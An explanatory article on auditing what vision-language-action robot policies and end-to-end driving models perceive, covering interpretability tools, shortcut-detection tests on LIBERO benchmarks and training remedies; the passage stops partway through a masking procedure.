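# Auditing what robots and self-driving cars perceive before they act

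## How robots and self-driving cars turn sensor data into action, and what an audit must show

A perception audit examines what a robot or self-driving car registered through its sensors and whether that information produced the machine's actions. It focuses on the policy, the trained model that maps observations, such as camera images and the positions of a robot's joints, to actions. Engineers long built control systems from separate programs, such as one to find objects and another to plan a path, and an examiner could inspect the output of each. Many developers now train a single neural network to turn images into movement. In robots, this is often a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy built on a network that has already learned from images and text on the web. A VLA takes images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" and outputs motion. In self-driving cars, the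 equivalent is an end-to-end driving model, which maps sensor data to a planned path.

Such a network can act correctly for the wrong reason. Suppose a robot arm learned from demonstrations in which the cup always stood to the left of the sink. It may locate the cup in the current image, or it may reach to the left of the sink regardless of what is there. In the kitchen where it was trained, both methods lead to a successful grasp. Researchers call a cue like the sink's position a shortcut, because it predicts the right action in the training data but isn't what makes the action right. How an auditor can tell the two methods apart depends on the system's design.

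### Modular stacks and end-to-end models

A modular driving stack passes information through a fixed sequence of programs. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe the usual order in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026). Sensors (cameras, radar, satellite positioning, and lidar, which measures distance with laser light) supply raw data. A localisation layer compares the data with a map to locate the vehicle. The perception module detects and classifies objects and estimates their positions and velocities, and the prediction module forecasts their paths over the next several seconds. The planning module then generates a path for the vehicle, and the control layer converts that path into steering, throttle and braking. Cars also track objects by linking detections of the same object across successive frames.

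Each module passes data to the next in a format that an engineer chose, so an auditor can read what the system detected. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on vehicle sensors, describes this architecture in cars, ground robots and drones and traces how errors move through it. In one example, an attacker's laser signals create a false vehicle at medium range. The tracker treats it as a continuing object, the prediction module extends its motion into the car's path, and the planner makes the car brake hard. An auditor can inspect the output of each step to identify the module where the error entered.

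This readability can make planning worse. A detector tuned for detection scores may serve the planner badly, as *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out, and a planner that works from a simplified scene loses whatever else the sensors recorded. Developers address this mismatch with end-to-end training, which optimises the entire mapping from driving inputs to a driving action or planned path as one learned system. Training uses the error in the final path to adjust every layer, so the intermediate values take whatever form improves the path, and nobody has to specify that one of them means "pedestrian". Tesla adopted this approach in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, which, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez, replaced everything from camera input to vehicle actuation with a single network. Axios' *Waymo says there's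 no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) lists Wayve and Waabi as companies taking the same approach.

However, an auditor cannot infer from the label "end-to-end" whether a model has readable outputs. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) distinguishes end-to-end models that skip perception steps altogether from those that learn object detection or depth estimation as side tasks. UniAD, an influential research model that Guan and colleagues discuss, includes detection, tracking, mapping and prediction, all organized and trained to support the final plan. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, the Waymo researcher Dragomir Anguelov says that end-to-end is a training strategy, not an architecture.

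Waymo's own system falls in between. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one component fuses camera, lidar and radar data and outputs a list of objects together with embeddings, which are learned vectors whose entries have no human-assigned meaning. A decoder turns both into candidate paths, and a separate validation layer checks the paths before the car follows them. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) defends the design by arguing that people can hardly understand how a purely end-to-end system reaches its decisions. Waymo competes with the companies that build such systems, and neither post offers measurements that compare the designs. Still, the object list has a practical benefit, because engineers who know what was in the scene can check whether the list contains it.

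The list doesn't show whether the planner used it. The decoder also receives the embeddings, so the pedestrian may have influenced the path through the list, through the embeddings, or through neither. An auditor who finds the pedestrian in the list knows that the system detected the pedestrian, but still has to show that the car slowed down for that reason.

### One camera frame through a vision-language-action model

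Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, divide a VLA into three parts: a visual encoder, a language backbone that combines information from the images and words, and an action decoder that produces commands. Some decoders generate actions one token at a time, like words. Others compute the motor values in a single pass, and others use flow matching, which starts from random numbers and refines them into a movement. Two widely studied models, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, use flow matching in an action expert, a part of the network that generates the motion from what the vision-language part has computed. The models differ in how they connect these two parts.

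The first example is π0.5, a model controlling a mobile robot that is clearing a kitchen counter. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot with four cameras, one facing forward, one backward and one on each wrist. The visual encoder divides each image into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. The model receives the robot's joint positions as text and turns them into vectors too, along with the words of the instruction. It then processes the patches and words as tokens in one sequence.

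As the sequence passes through each layer of the backbone, every token's vector takes in information from other tokens, and attention weights set how much it takes from each. The vector for the patch that shows the cup can then encode that the instruction mentions a cup, as well as colour and outline. Researchers call these internal vectors activations.

Before it moves, π0.5 writes a short subtask, for instance "pick up the cup". Black and colleagues express the whole policy as a product:

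π(a, s | o, ℓ) = π(a | o, s) × π(s | o, ℓ)

In this equation, o stands for the images and joint positions, ℓ for the overall instruction, s for the written subtask and a for the action chunk, a short sequence of future movements. The right-hand factor picks the subtask, and the left-hand factor picks the movements. Because ℓ does not appear in the left-hand factor, the overall instruction affects the movements only through the subtask.

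The action expert then generates the chunk. In training it saw mixtures of random noise x₀ and a demonstrated movement x₁,

xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁,

with t between 0 and 1, and learned to predict the direction from the noise to the movement, x₁ − x₀. In operation it starts from fresh noise and takes ten small steps in the directions it predicts. Out come target positions for the arms, grippers and torso and target speeds for the wheeled base, at 50 commands per second. Simple controllers follow these targets without any further path planning or collision detection, so no later module holds a list of objects against which it could check the reach.

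The action expert of π0.5 is a second set of weights, with about 300 million parameters compared with roughly three billion in the backbone. *π0* (2024), the paper on the preceding model, introduced this arrangement. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, explain that the expert and backbone share one stack of layers, and that the action tokens attend to the image and word tokens at each successive block. The expert can therefore receive the word "cup" either by attending to the word itself or by attending to image patches that already contain information from it.

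GR00T N1.7 uses a vision-language model called Cosmos-Reason2-2B, followed by a separate 32-layer action network (NVIDIA, 2026). According to Jetson AI Lab's *Isaac GR00T N1.7 on Jetson Thor*, a guide to running the model on a robot's onboard computer, the software keeps only 16 of the 28 text layers and discards the rest before the model runs. The action network receives the vectors from the sixteenth layer. Its layers alternate between self-attention and cross-attention, a scheme that *GR00T N1* (2025) described for the original model. In self-attention layers, the action tokens exchange information with each other and with the robot's state, while in cross-attention layers they draw on the image and word vectors. N1.7 includes word tokens only at every fourth layer. The refinement loop runs four times by default. Because the image and word vectors stay the same throughout, an optimised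 version prepares them for attention once and reuses them.

This difference determines where an auditor needs to look. In GR00T, all the camera information that the action network receives comes through the backbone's output, where an auditor can record or replace it. In π0.5, the expert reads the backbone at many depths, and a fact may reach it at only some of them. When Wulff and Cangelosi altered the instructions, the effects in GR00T N1.7 clustered in the early cross-attention layers, while those in π0.5 spread over the earliest and some later layers. They treat the architectural explanation as a hypothesis because the models also differ in other ways. Neither model has a variable called "position of cup" or a dedicated module for visual grounding, which means finding what a word refers to in the current image.

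A chunk also covers a stretch of time. In one set of tests on the simulated benchmark LIBERO, π0.5 predicted ten actions from each observation, and the robot carried out five before the next observation. An auditor who pairs each movement with the latest camera frame will sometimes pair it with a frame the model had not yet processed.

### Five claims about a moved cup

Return to the arm that learned with the cup to the left of the sink. The auditor moves the cup to the right, puts a bowl in its old place, and gives the instruction "pick up the cup". The arm reaches left and closes on the bowl. It is tempting to conclude that the robot did not see the cup, but "seeing the cup" can stand for five separate claims:

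- the information is present in the network;
- the model attends to it;
- the action depends on it;
- the dependence survives changed conditions;
- the model's own account reports it.

Presence means that someone with access to the activations could recover where the cup now stands. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) found that simple classifiers could recover the requested target from π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 with essentially perfect accuracy, although the same policies followed their targets unreliably. The classifiers used the networks' internal representations of the instruction, so their success shows that the networks distinguish "cup" from "bowl", but not whether they encode that the cup is on the right. To test for position, the auditor needs scenes in which the cup has moved, because otherwise its current and usual positions are the same.

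The model attends to the cup if its attention weights concentrate on the patches to the right of the sink as it processes the word "cup". Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of attention in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* by moving objects in simulation. In π0.5, the attention from an object's name followed the object to its new place, but the arm mostly went to the old one. In the older π0, the attention did not follow the object, though the robot's visible mistake was the same.

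The robot's movement depends on the cup's position if changing only that position would change the movement. This dependence can be partial. When Zhang and colleagues blocked the route by which image patches take in the instruction, π0.5 stopped reaching moved objects; when they blocked the direct route from instruction to action, it reached them more often. So the object's actual position influenced the arm's movement, but a remembered position usually influenced it more. A report that the policy "ignores the cup" would be wrong and would lead the developer to repair the wrong part.

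Any finding of dependence also needs a stated range of distances, lighting, camera positions and surrounding objects over which it holds. In one of the same team's tests, π0.5 reached every target less than 20 centimetres from its training position, 55% of those at 20 to 30 centimetres, and 24% of those farther away. The test used few scenes, four in each of the two nearer groups and ten in the farthest, but it shows that an auditor who moves the cup by only a hand's width may pass a policy that fails when the cup is at the other end of the counter.

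The remaining evidence is the model's own explanation of its action. For π0.5, the obvious candidate is the written subtask, "pick up the cup", which the action expert receives as input. But the subtask doesn't give the cup's location, so it fits a reach to the right and a reach to the left equally well. Black and colleagues also trained the model to write bounding boxes, the coordinates of a rectangle around an object, before it writes the subtask. If the model put a box around the cup on the right and then reached left, the box would reveal a conflict that the subtask doesn't show. A faithful explanation names what actually produced the action, so in this case it would have to mention the cup's usual place.

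Few of these claims imply one another. If an action depends on something, the network must carry information about it. But the network can carry that information, or attend to it, without the action depending on it. A correct sentence from the model doesn't establish any of the other claims.

### Tools for looking inside the network

An attention map shows how strongly a model's attention weights draw on each part of the input, usually as a heat map over the camera image. The auditor has to state which tokens the map is for, because the map for the word "cup" and the map for the action tokens can highlight different places. The map can support the claim that the model attends to the cup, but on its own it can't support any claim about what moved the arm.

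A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to read a fact from a network's activations. If a probe recovers the cup's position in scenes it was not trained on, the activations contain that position. The probe's accuracy is weak evidence of how the network uses that information. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) distinguishes structures that hold the policy's estimate of the current state from structures that command movement, and reports that probe accuracy does not separate the two but editing them does. When the researchers wrote a false wrist angle into an estimate, the robot turned its wrist the opposite way to correct for it.

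Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another to see what they cause. For the cup, the auditor runs the policy once with the cup on the left and once with it on the right, then repeats the left-hand run with the image activations from the right-hand run put in at a chosen layer. If the arm now heads right, those activations carry the cup's position to the action. Wulff and Cangelosi give the general measure, for a "clean" and a deliberately "corrupted" input:

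effect = M(corrupted run with the clean activation inserted) − M(corrupted run)

M can be any single number that scores the output. In their study, it is the gap between the predicted movement and a recorded demonstration. This lets them identify where the instruction influences the action, but they note that it does not show whether the model interprets the instruction correctly. Patching supports claims of dependence, and it requires an extra run of the model for every layer and position tested.

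Each number in an activation mixes many quantities. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that addresses this by rewriting the activation as a few active features, chosen from a much larger set of learned directions. People then try to work out what each feature stands for by looking at the images that activate it. A feature that is active whenever a cup is in view is evidence of presence. To test use, *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) relies on steering, in which the researcher holds the feature at a large value while the model runs and watches whether the behaviour changes.

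None of these instruments alone shows that a dependence holds when conditions change. To show that, the auditor has to repeat the test under the conditions that matter.

### What weights, queries and logs allow

How many of the five claims an auditor can examine depends on what the developer hands over.

| Claim | With the weights | With query access only | With logs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information is present | Probes, SAEs | Indirect: a response to the fact implies its presence | Only where the machine recorded activations or object lists |
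| Model attends to it | Attention maps | No | Only where the machine recorded attention |
| Action depends on it | Patching, blocking of routes, edited images | Edited images, moved objects | Correlation across recorded episodes |
| Dependence survives changes | The same tests under many conditions | The same tests under many conditions | Only the conditions that happened to occur |
| Own account reports it | Compare the account with what drives the action inside | Compare the account with responses to edits | Compare the account with what the machine did |

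An auditor with access to a model's weights can do everything described in this section, and the weights of some important models are public. Wulff and Cangelosi used public versions of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 and a single graphics processor. The version an auditor studies should be the one that runs on the machine, but the two often differ slightly. The Jetson AI Lab guide describes compressing GR00T N1.7 to lower numerical precision, which cuts the time for one inference from about 126 milliseconds to 40. Task success stayed level, but the average error against recorded movements rose from 0.0131 to 0.0158. An auditor who probes the uncompressed model should at least confirm that the compressed one gives the same actions on the test scenes.

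With query access, an auditor can send inputs and receive outputs but cannot see the computation. NVIDIA's release includes a server that provides this access by receiving an observation and returning an action. The auditor can submit a frame twice, once as recorded and once with the cup edited out, and compare the movements. With a simulator or a real robot, the auditor can also run complete rollouts, in which the policy controls a whole attempt at a task. Because flow matching starts from random noise, two identical queries may return different movements, so a single pair of outputs proves little. Zhang and colleagues drew 32 samples at one state to show the effect of a change to the policy. Their results also show a limit of query access, because the same wrong reach can occur with intact or weak visual grounding and an auditor cannot distinguish the two from behaviour alone.

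An auditor who has only logs cannot change anything to see how the system responds. Logs from a modular stack may contain the detected objects, their tracks and the predicted paths, which is often most of what an investigation needs. Logs from an end-to-end model or a vision-language-action (VLA) model may contain little beyond camera frames and commands. In that case, the auditor can establish that the cup was in view, that the subtask was "pick up the cup" and that the arm went left, and can search for other episodes in which the cup was somewhere else.

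Logs are more useful if the auditor can also run the model, because recorded frames can then serve as test inputs. A replay is realistic only until the model departs from the recorded movement. After that, the frames no longer show what the cameras would have seen, and other road users do not react to what the model does. Waymo compares this to stepping into a video replay. Guan and colleagues add that scores based on the distance between the planned and recorded paths often fail to capture how well the policy avoids collisions and recovers from its own mistakes. Reconstructing a VLA's movement exactly also requires the software version and the random noise from which the movement started, so an auditor who may later have to rely on logs should ask the developer to record both.

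## Testing whether a policy uses the scene or a memorised shortcut

An auditor can look for shortcuts without examining the network's internals, by changing one thing in the scene or the instruction and watching where the robot goes. Most published results come from LIBERO, the simulated tabletop benchmark on which developers usually report a VLA's success rate. Its four main suites (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long) have ten tasks each, and each task has 50 human demonstrations for training and 50 starting arrangements for testing.

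### The tests in order

The auditor first measures the policy's success rate under normal conditions, because if the policy already fails there, its failure on a harder test reveals little. A high success rate doesn't rule out a shortcut, because the test scenes may hardly differ from the training scenes. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026) reports that in six of LIBERO's ten Object tasks, the target never moves across the 50 test arrangements, and in the other four it moves by at most 1.9 centimetres.

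The normal success rate also depends on how many predicted actions the robot carries out before its next observation. On the Object tasks, π0.5 scored 85.7% at its default of 50 actions and 98.2% at ten, so the auditor should choose one number and keep it for every later test. The precision of the measured rate depends on the number of rollouts. With 200 rollouts, the 95% margin of error can reach seven percentage points.

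Next, the auditor moves the target and changes nothing else. A grounded policy, which works out its action from the current scene and instruction, reaches for the new position, while a shortcut policy reaches for the old one. Ide and colleagues shifted the target by 4 to 12 centimetres and kept only placements where a separate model succeeded at least 75% of the time, which is evidence that the task was still possible. The models π0.5 and X-VLA, which had both scored about 98% on the normal arrangements, scored 89.5% and 22.1% on the shifted ones.

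Larger shifts defeat π0.5 as well. Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, a paper from the company Ragento, saw its success fall from 91% at 7 centimetres to 60% at 14, 11% at 28 and zero at 35. At the largest distance the object lay beyond the arm's reach in five of the ten tasks, so the auditor has to check that a failed task was feasible. (π0.5 also failed the five that were.)

A harder version of this test swaps the target with another object. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, then moved the object now in the target's old place by 10 centimetres. In all nine rollouts, π0.5 followed that object to its new position and picked it up, although the instruction named the target. The policy used its cameras to guide the arm but chose which object to pick up by where the target usually stood.

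The third test changes the instruction but not the scene, for example from "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce" when both are on the table. A grounded policy picks up the sauce, while a policy that infers the task from the scene picks up the soup again. In *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), substitutions of this kind reduced success almost to zero, and the models tended to repeat the original task.

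Some newer policies fail in another way, by responding to a changed instruction with a different memorised movement. When Chen and colleagues changed several parts of the instruction at once, π0.5 carried out a third task from its demonstrations in 21 of 30 rollouts. Across 381 rollouts with altered instructions or layouts, π0.5 followed a familiar behaviour in 69% and did what the change required, or nearly so, in 27%. For GR00T N1.7 the figures were 73% and 14%.

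The auditor then removes the instruction. This test is informative only if the scene allows at least two plausible tasks, because a person who saw one bottle next to one basket might also guess correctly. In such a scene, a grounded policy lacks the information to choose the right task, so its success should fall to about the rate of guessing. A policy that relies on the scene to choose its task performs as before. Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT, a widely used open model, did almost as well on the Object suite with an empty instruction, and lost much of its success only on the Long suite.

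A drop in success after a change of wording can mislead in the opposite direction. When Ide and colleagues added two ordinary, irrelevant words to the instructions, the success rate of one version of SmolVLA, a small open model, fell by 76 points. Yet the same model switched tasks when given another task's instruction, so it did depend on the text, even though irrelevant changes in wording could make it fail.

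The last changes are to lighting, camera pose and distractors (extra objects that have nothing to do with the task). None of them changes which object the robot should pick up or where that object is, so a grounded policy should still succeed. A shortcut policy fails only if the change disturbs its cue. For example, a policy that has memorised a reach to the left of the sink could pass every lighting test. Chen and colleagues call these changes nuisance perturbations, and they call changes that require a different action counterfactual perturbations. They report the two separately. An average over both can hide a complete failure on the counterfactual perturbations.

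Much of the models' apparent robustness to poor lighting probably comes from the wrist camera, whose close view changes little with the lighting. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the external camera and kept the wrist camera, three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of rollouts. With every camera black, success fell almost to zero.

### Where the gripper first closes

Task success is a coarse measure because very different rollouts can get the same score. An arm that goes to the wrong cup and an arm that goes to the right cup but fumbles the grasp both count as failures. Successes differ too. Higham, Izzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is Success All You Need?*, describe a rollout in which π0.5 dropped a bowl, picked it up again and still met the goal. They recommend recording measures such as smoothness of motion and total gripper movement alongside the success rate.

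To detect a shortcut, the auditor can record where the gripper is when it first closes. By then the policy has chosen an object, and its skill at lifting and placing doesn't yet matter. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues used this measure in *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) on policies trained on two tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle. At test time they paired each instruction with the other task's angle. They counted a rollout as a shortcut if the gripper first closed nearer to the bowl associated with the camera angle in training than to the bowl specified in the instruction.

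With the pairings crossed, both models had low success rates, but they failed for different reasons and need different repairs. π0 succeeded in 0% of rollouts and went for the wrong bowl in 99%. SmolVLA succeeded in 10% and never went for the wrong bowl, so it must have failed for some other reason, perhaps because it grasps poorly from an unfamiliar viewpoint.

This measure suits tasks that begin with a grasp and whose possible targets are well apart. For a wider range of tasks, Chen and colleagues had a person label each rollout by the behaviour it resembled. A second person independently labelled 117 of the 381 rollouts, and the two agreed in 91% of cases on whether the robot was repeating a familiar behaviour.

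### Scores on LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus

Two extensions of LIBERO turn these tests into benchmarks. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) varies the appearance of objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself and the surroundings. The position test on the public leaderboard swaps the positions of objects, and the task test asks for a different object or action. In the original results, OpenVLA and π0 scored zero on both, but OpenVLA scored 0.52 overall because it did well where a memorised movement still worked.

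The original task scores are unreliable. Chen and colleagues report that the released code read the instruction from a file name that never changed, so a policy could receive the old instruction while the simulator checked for the new task. When they supplied the correct instruction, π0.5 averaged 26% on new tasks, compared with about 1% on the leaderboard. They also wrote a program that was given the exact position of every object. It succeeded in 90 of 100 attempts at the new tasks in the Object suite, where π0.5 succeeded in 11%, so most of the remaining failures are due to the policy. An auditor can avoid the instruction error by logging the exact text that reaches the model.

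The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the four suites. The first two rows come from Chen and colleagues' corrected tests. The others are the developers' own results, from *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) and from Singh and Kanjilal.

| Model | Normal | Reworded instruction | Changed appearance | Swapped positions | New task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96 | 96 | 87 | 27 | 26 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 93 | 92 | 77 | 1 | 20 |
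| HABILIS Brain 0 | not given | 93 | 72 | 18 | 21 |
| RageVLA | 96 | 93 | 72 | 59 | 52 |

LIBERO-Plus contains 10,030 variants of the LIBERO tasks. They alter the object layout, camera viewpoint, starting pose of the arm, instruction wording, lighting, background and image noise. In the 2025 results, changes to the camera viewpoint and starting pose lowered scores the most. OpenVLA-OFT's score fell from 97.1% to 59.7% when the camera moved and to 37.2% when the arm started in another pose, but was still 92.4% with a new background.

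Overall LIBERO-Plus scores have since risen. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for a world action model, a policy that also learns to predict how the scene will develop, and 85.7% for π0.5. The world action model reached 96.2% under changed starting poses, though its developers acknowledge that their method doesn't solve viewpoint shifts or large rearrangements of the scene. π0.5 can score 85.7% on LIBERO-Plus but 27% when objects trade places because most LIBERO-Plus variants leave the target where it was.

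Ide and colleagues found that LIBERO-Plus appends its own settings, such as "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381", to the instruction in 84.7% of variants. Removing this text raised the scores of two SmolVLA models by up to 51.7 points and changed those of eight other models by at most 8.2 points. A low LIBERO-Plus score for SmolVLA may therefore be weak evidence that the model handles changes in camera or lighting poorly.

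*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) adds changes during a rollout, such as moving the object after the arm has started moving. Across 17 policies, these changes lowered the success rate by an average of 26.5 points. GR00T N1.7 fell from 90.4% to 63.9% and MolmoAct2, another recent VLA, from 97.2% to 76.9%. The benchmark tests only eight tasks, so small differences between models mean little.

### Why training permits the shortcut

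In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA twice on the same demonstrations, once normally and once with the instructions hidden. On 24 household tasks from the simulated benchmark RoboCasa, the model without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts and the normal one in 47.8%. On LIBERO's Object suite, the success rates were 99.6% without instructions and 98.8% with them. On the Goal suite, where all ten tasks share one scene, the model without instructions succeeded in 9.8% of attempts, close to the 10% or so expected from choosing a task at random, and the normal one succeeded in 97.4%.

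These figures show that the RoboCasa tests hardly require the instruction. They don't prove that the normally trained model ignores the instruction, and its score of 97.4% on the Goal suite shows that it can use language when a task requires it.

Information theory explains why training doesn't force a model to do so. Let v be the scene, ℓ the instruction and a the action. The entropy H(ℓ | v) measures in bits how uncertain the instruction remains once the scene is known:

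H(ℓ | v) = −Σ p(ℓ | v) log₂ p(ℓ | v), averaged over scenes.

The conditional mutual information I(a; ℓ | v) measures how strongly action and instruction are linked once the scene is known. It equals the uncertainty about the instruction before seeing the action, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

I(a; ℓ | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v).

The last term cannot be negative, so

I(a; ℓ | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

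Suppose every scene in the training data comes with exactly one task. Then p(ℓ | v) = 1, the entropy is −1 × log₂ 1 = 0 bits, and the instruction adds no information about the action beyond what is in the scene. A policy that ignores language fits the data as well as one that understands it. Now suppose each scene comes with two equally likely tasks. The entropy is −(½ log₂ ½ + ½ log₂ ½) = 1 bit. If the two tasks need different movements, the instruction can be identified from the action, so H(ℓ | a, v) is 0 and the instruction provides one full bit of information about the action. A policy that ignores language now does the wrong task half the time, which increases its training error.

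Real datasets are often close to the first case. If one task accounts for 95% of the demonstrations in a scene, the entropy is only about 0.29 bits, and a policy that ignores the instruction can still be right in nineteen demonstrations out of twenty. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes another imbalance, between the many different images and movements in a demonstration and its single sentence.

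The same argument applies to the moved cup. If x is the target's position, then I(a; x | ℓ) ≤ H(x | ℓ). In the six LIBERO-Object tasks whose target never moves, the right-hand side is 0, so a policy can imitate the demonstrations without learning to locate the object.

The bound shows only that a policy that uses the instruction and one that relies on a shortcut can fit the data equally well. Lian and colleagues are wrong to conclude that it prevents a model from learning to use the instruction. The model's design and earlier training also affect which policy it learns. Gerigk and colleagues trained several models on the same two-camera demonstrations, and the models' shortcut rates ranged from 0% to 100%. An auditor who knows that a dataset permits a shortcut therefore still has to test the model.

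### The car's own motion as a shortcut

Driving researchers encountered this problem before VLAs existed, and the usual cue was the car's own past motion. A car mostly continues what it was doing a moment ago, so a network that receives its recent speeds can predict a human driver's next action with little help from the cameras. If m is the past motion, the bound becomes I(a; v | m) ≤ H(a | m), and the right-hand side is small on an open road.

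In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), the Waymo researchers Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale warned that a network could learn to stop at a stop sign only when its recent motion shows that it is already slowing down. The human driver's braking supplies that cue in training, but on the road the network has to start braking by itself. To counter this, they withheld the past motion in half of the training examples. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine named the wider problem in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). They gave the example of a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that can see the light may learn to brake because the light is on and ignore the pedestrian who made the driver brake, so the extra information can make it drive worse. The same year, Codevilla and colleagues described an "inertia problem" in simulated driving. A stationary car in the training data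 nearly always stays stationary in the next frame, and their models, once stopped, often failed to start again.

The shortcut reappeared in the evaluation of modern end-to-end models. In 2023, Zhai and colleagues built a small network that received the car's past path and speed but no camera or lidar data. On nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives, its planned paths were closer to the human driver's than those of leading camera-based models. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2024), Li, Yu and colleagues attributed this partly to the data, because the car drives straight in roughly three quarters of nuScenes.

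NAVSIM, a benchmark from Dauner and colleagues (2024), leaves out the easiest scenes and scores each plan in a short simulation. A network given only the car's own motion and intended direction still scored about 66 out of 100, compared with 84 for the best models with cameras and lidar. The problem remains current. As the previous section described, Guan and colleagues warned in 2026 about scores based on distance from a recorded path.

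An auditor of a driving model can make the same comparison by training a network without sensor input and scoring it on the same test. If that network scores close to the full model, the test reveals little about perception. The auditor can also start the car from a standstill at a light that turns green, or keep the camera images and change only the speed history. Unlike a model that relies on past motion, one that uses the scene reliably moves off when the light changes and brakes for a pedestrian even if its recent speeds show no braking.

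### Training against shortcuts

The most direct remedy is to collect demonstrations in which the same instruction requires different movements. Chen and colleagues did this by mirroring LIBERO scenes and the matching arm movements, then training on each original together with its mirrored copy. In a controlled comparison, π0.5's average success rate rose from 36% to 59% when positions were swapped, and from 21% to 28% on new tasks. Most of the gain on swapped positions came from the data, and the paired training added a few points.

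The method also worked on a real robot arm. After 400 demonstrations in a single layout, the policy succeeded at unseen positions in 3 of 40 trials. With paired training and the same number of demonstrations spread over four layouts, it succeeded in 35. Adding more demonstrations of the usual kind did not bring a similar improvement. Even when the researchers increased the original LIBERO data from a quarter to the full set, success on swapped positions and new tasks stayed at least 34 points below normal.

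The new scenes must also look different in the camera images. When Chen and colleagues mirrored the Object scenes front to back, the main landmarks stayed in similar parts of the image although the correct movement had changed, and normal success fell from 94% to 24%. The gain also does not extend to distinctions missing from the training data. Every Spatial instruction in training was about a bowl, and the retrained policy still picked up the bowl when the instruction named another object.

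RageVLA combines data from rearranged scenes with a separate detector that gives the policy a list of objects and their positions, which an auditor can read and alter. When Singh and Kanjilal shuffled the positions in the list but left the camera images correct, success on the Object tasks fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, so the policy acts on the list. All their results come from simulation and a single training run, and they didn't measure how much the data and the detector each contributed.

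Other methods change the training procedure but not the demonstrations. LangForce rewards actions from which the instruction can be inferred, and it raised success on SimplerEnv, another simulated benchmark, from 55.2% to 66.5%. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) first trains the action expert on images and movements alone, then adds language. In pick-and-place tests, this raised success with unseen objects from 56% to 84% for the same model design.

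Their LIBERO-PRO comparison is harder to interpret. APT averages 27% over swapped positions and new tasks, and π0.5 only 11%, but the π0.5 figures match the doubtful leaderboard. Under Chen and colleagues' corrected procedure, π0.5 averages about 26% on the same two tests. The comparison also suggests that emphasising language can reduce performance, because LangForce averaged 7% on swapped positions and π0.5 averaged 21%.

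Gerigk and colleagues propose task scrubbing, which makes the visual cue an unreliable guide while the policy learns. They attach a small classifier that tries to identify the task from the image features alone. The policy minimises

L = L_action + w × L_task,

where L_action is the error in the predicted movement, L_task is the classifier's error and w sets the strength of the second term. The classifier learns in the normal way, but a gradient-reversal step flips the sign of its training signal before it reaches the visual part of the network. That part therefore learns to make the classifier fail. The image features keep shifting, while the instruction remains a stable guide to the task.

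In the crossed-camera test, scrubbing raised the success of π0 from 0% to 48% and cut its shortcut rate from 99% to 0%, with almost no loss under normal conditions. SmolVLA's success rose from 10% to 73%. On a real two-armed robot, with cup colour and background as the misleading cues, its success rose from 47.5% to 92.5%. The results for π0.5 were worse. One of its three training runs kept a shortcut rate of about 90%, and its average success under normal conditions fell from 66% to 45%.

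Each experiment involved only two tasks, and the researchers chose w partly by its success on crossed pairings, the same kind of test they then reported. A developer who doesn't know the shortcut in advance cannot tune w that way, so gains in practice may be smaller. Later training can also bring a shortcut back. After Ide and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on one LIBERO task, its normal success rate stayed at 100%, but its success rate with moved targets fell from 93.3% to 34.7%. An auditor should therefore repeat the moved-target test after every round of fine-tuning, even when the normal score hasn't changed.

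## Changing the image to find what the action depends on

A moved-target test shows whether a policy follows the cup. If it doesn't, the auditor still has to find out what the policy follows instead. Because nobody can physically rearrange every shadow, poster and parked car in a scene, the auditor edits the camera image and compares the policy's actions before and after the edit. Each comparison uses a single moment, so the method needs query access but no rollouts.

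Auditors alter the image in two main ways. Random masking hides patches regardless of what they show. Object removal produces a counterfactual image, a copy with one object missing and everything else unchanged.

### Blurring random regions

The Interventional Significance Score (ISS), which Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Embodied Interpretability*, estimates how much a robot's action depends on each region of its camera images. The procedure for one frame is:

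1. Run the policy on the original images and record its action, a*.
2. Divide each image into a grid, for example 16 × 16 regions per camera, and draw a random mask that keeps each region with probability p.
3. Blur every region that the mask does not keep, and run the policy again to get a new action, aₖ.
4. Compute the squared change in the action, δₖ = ‖aₖ − a*‖².
5. Add δₖ to the running total of every region that this mask blurred.
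6. Repeat for N masks, then divide each total by N(1 − p), the number of masks expected to blur any one region.

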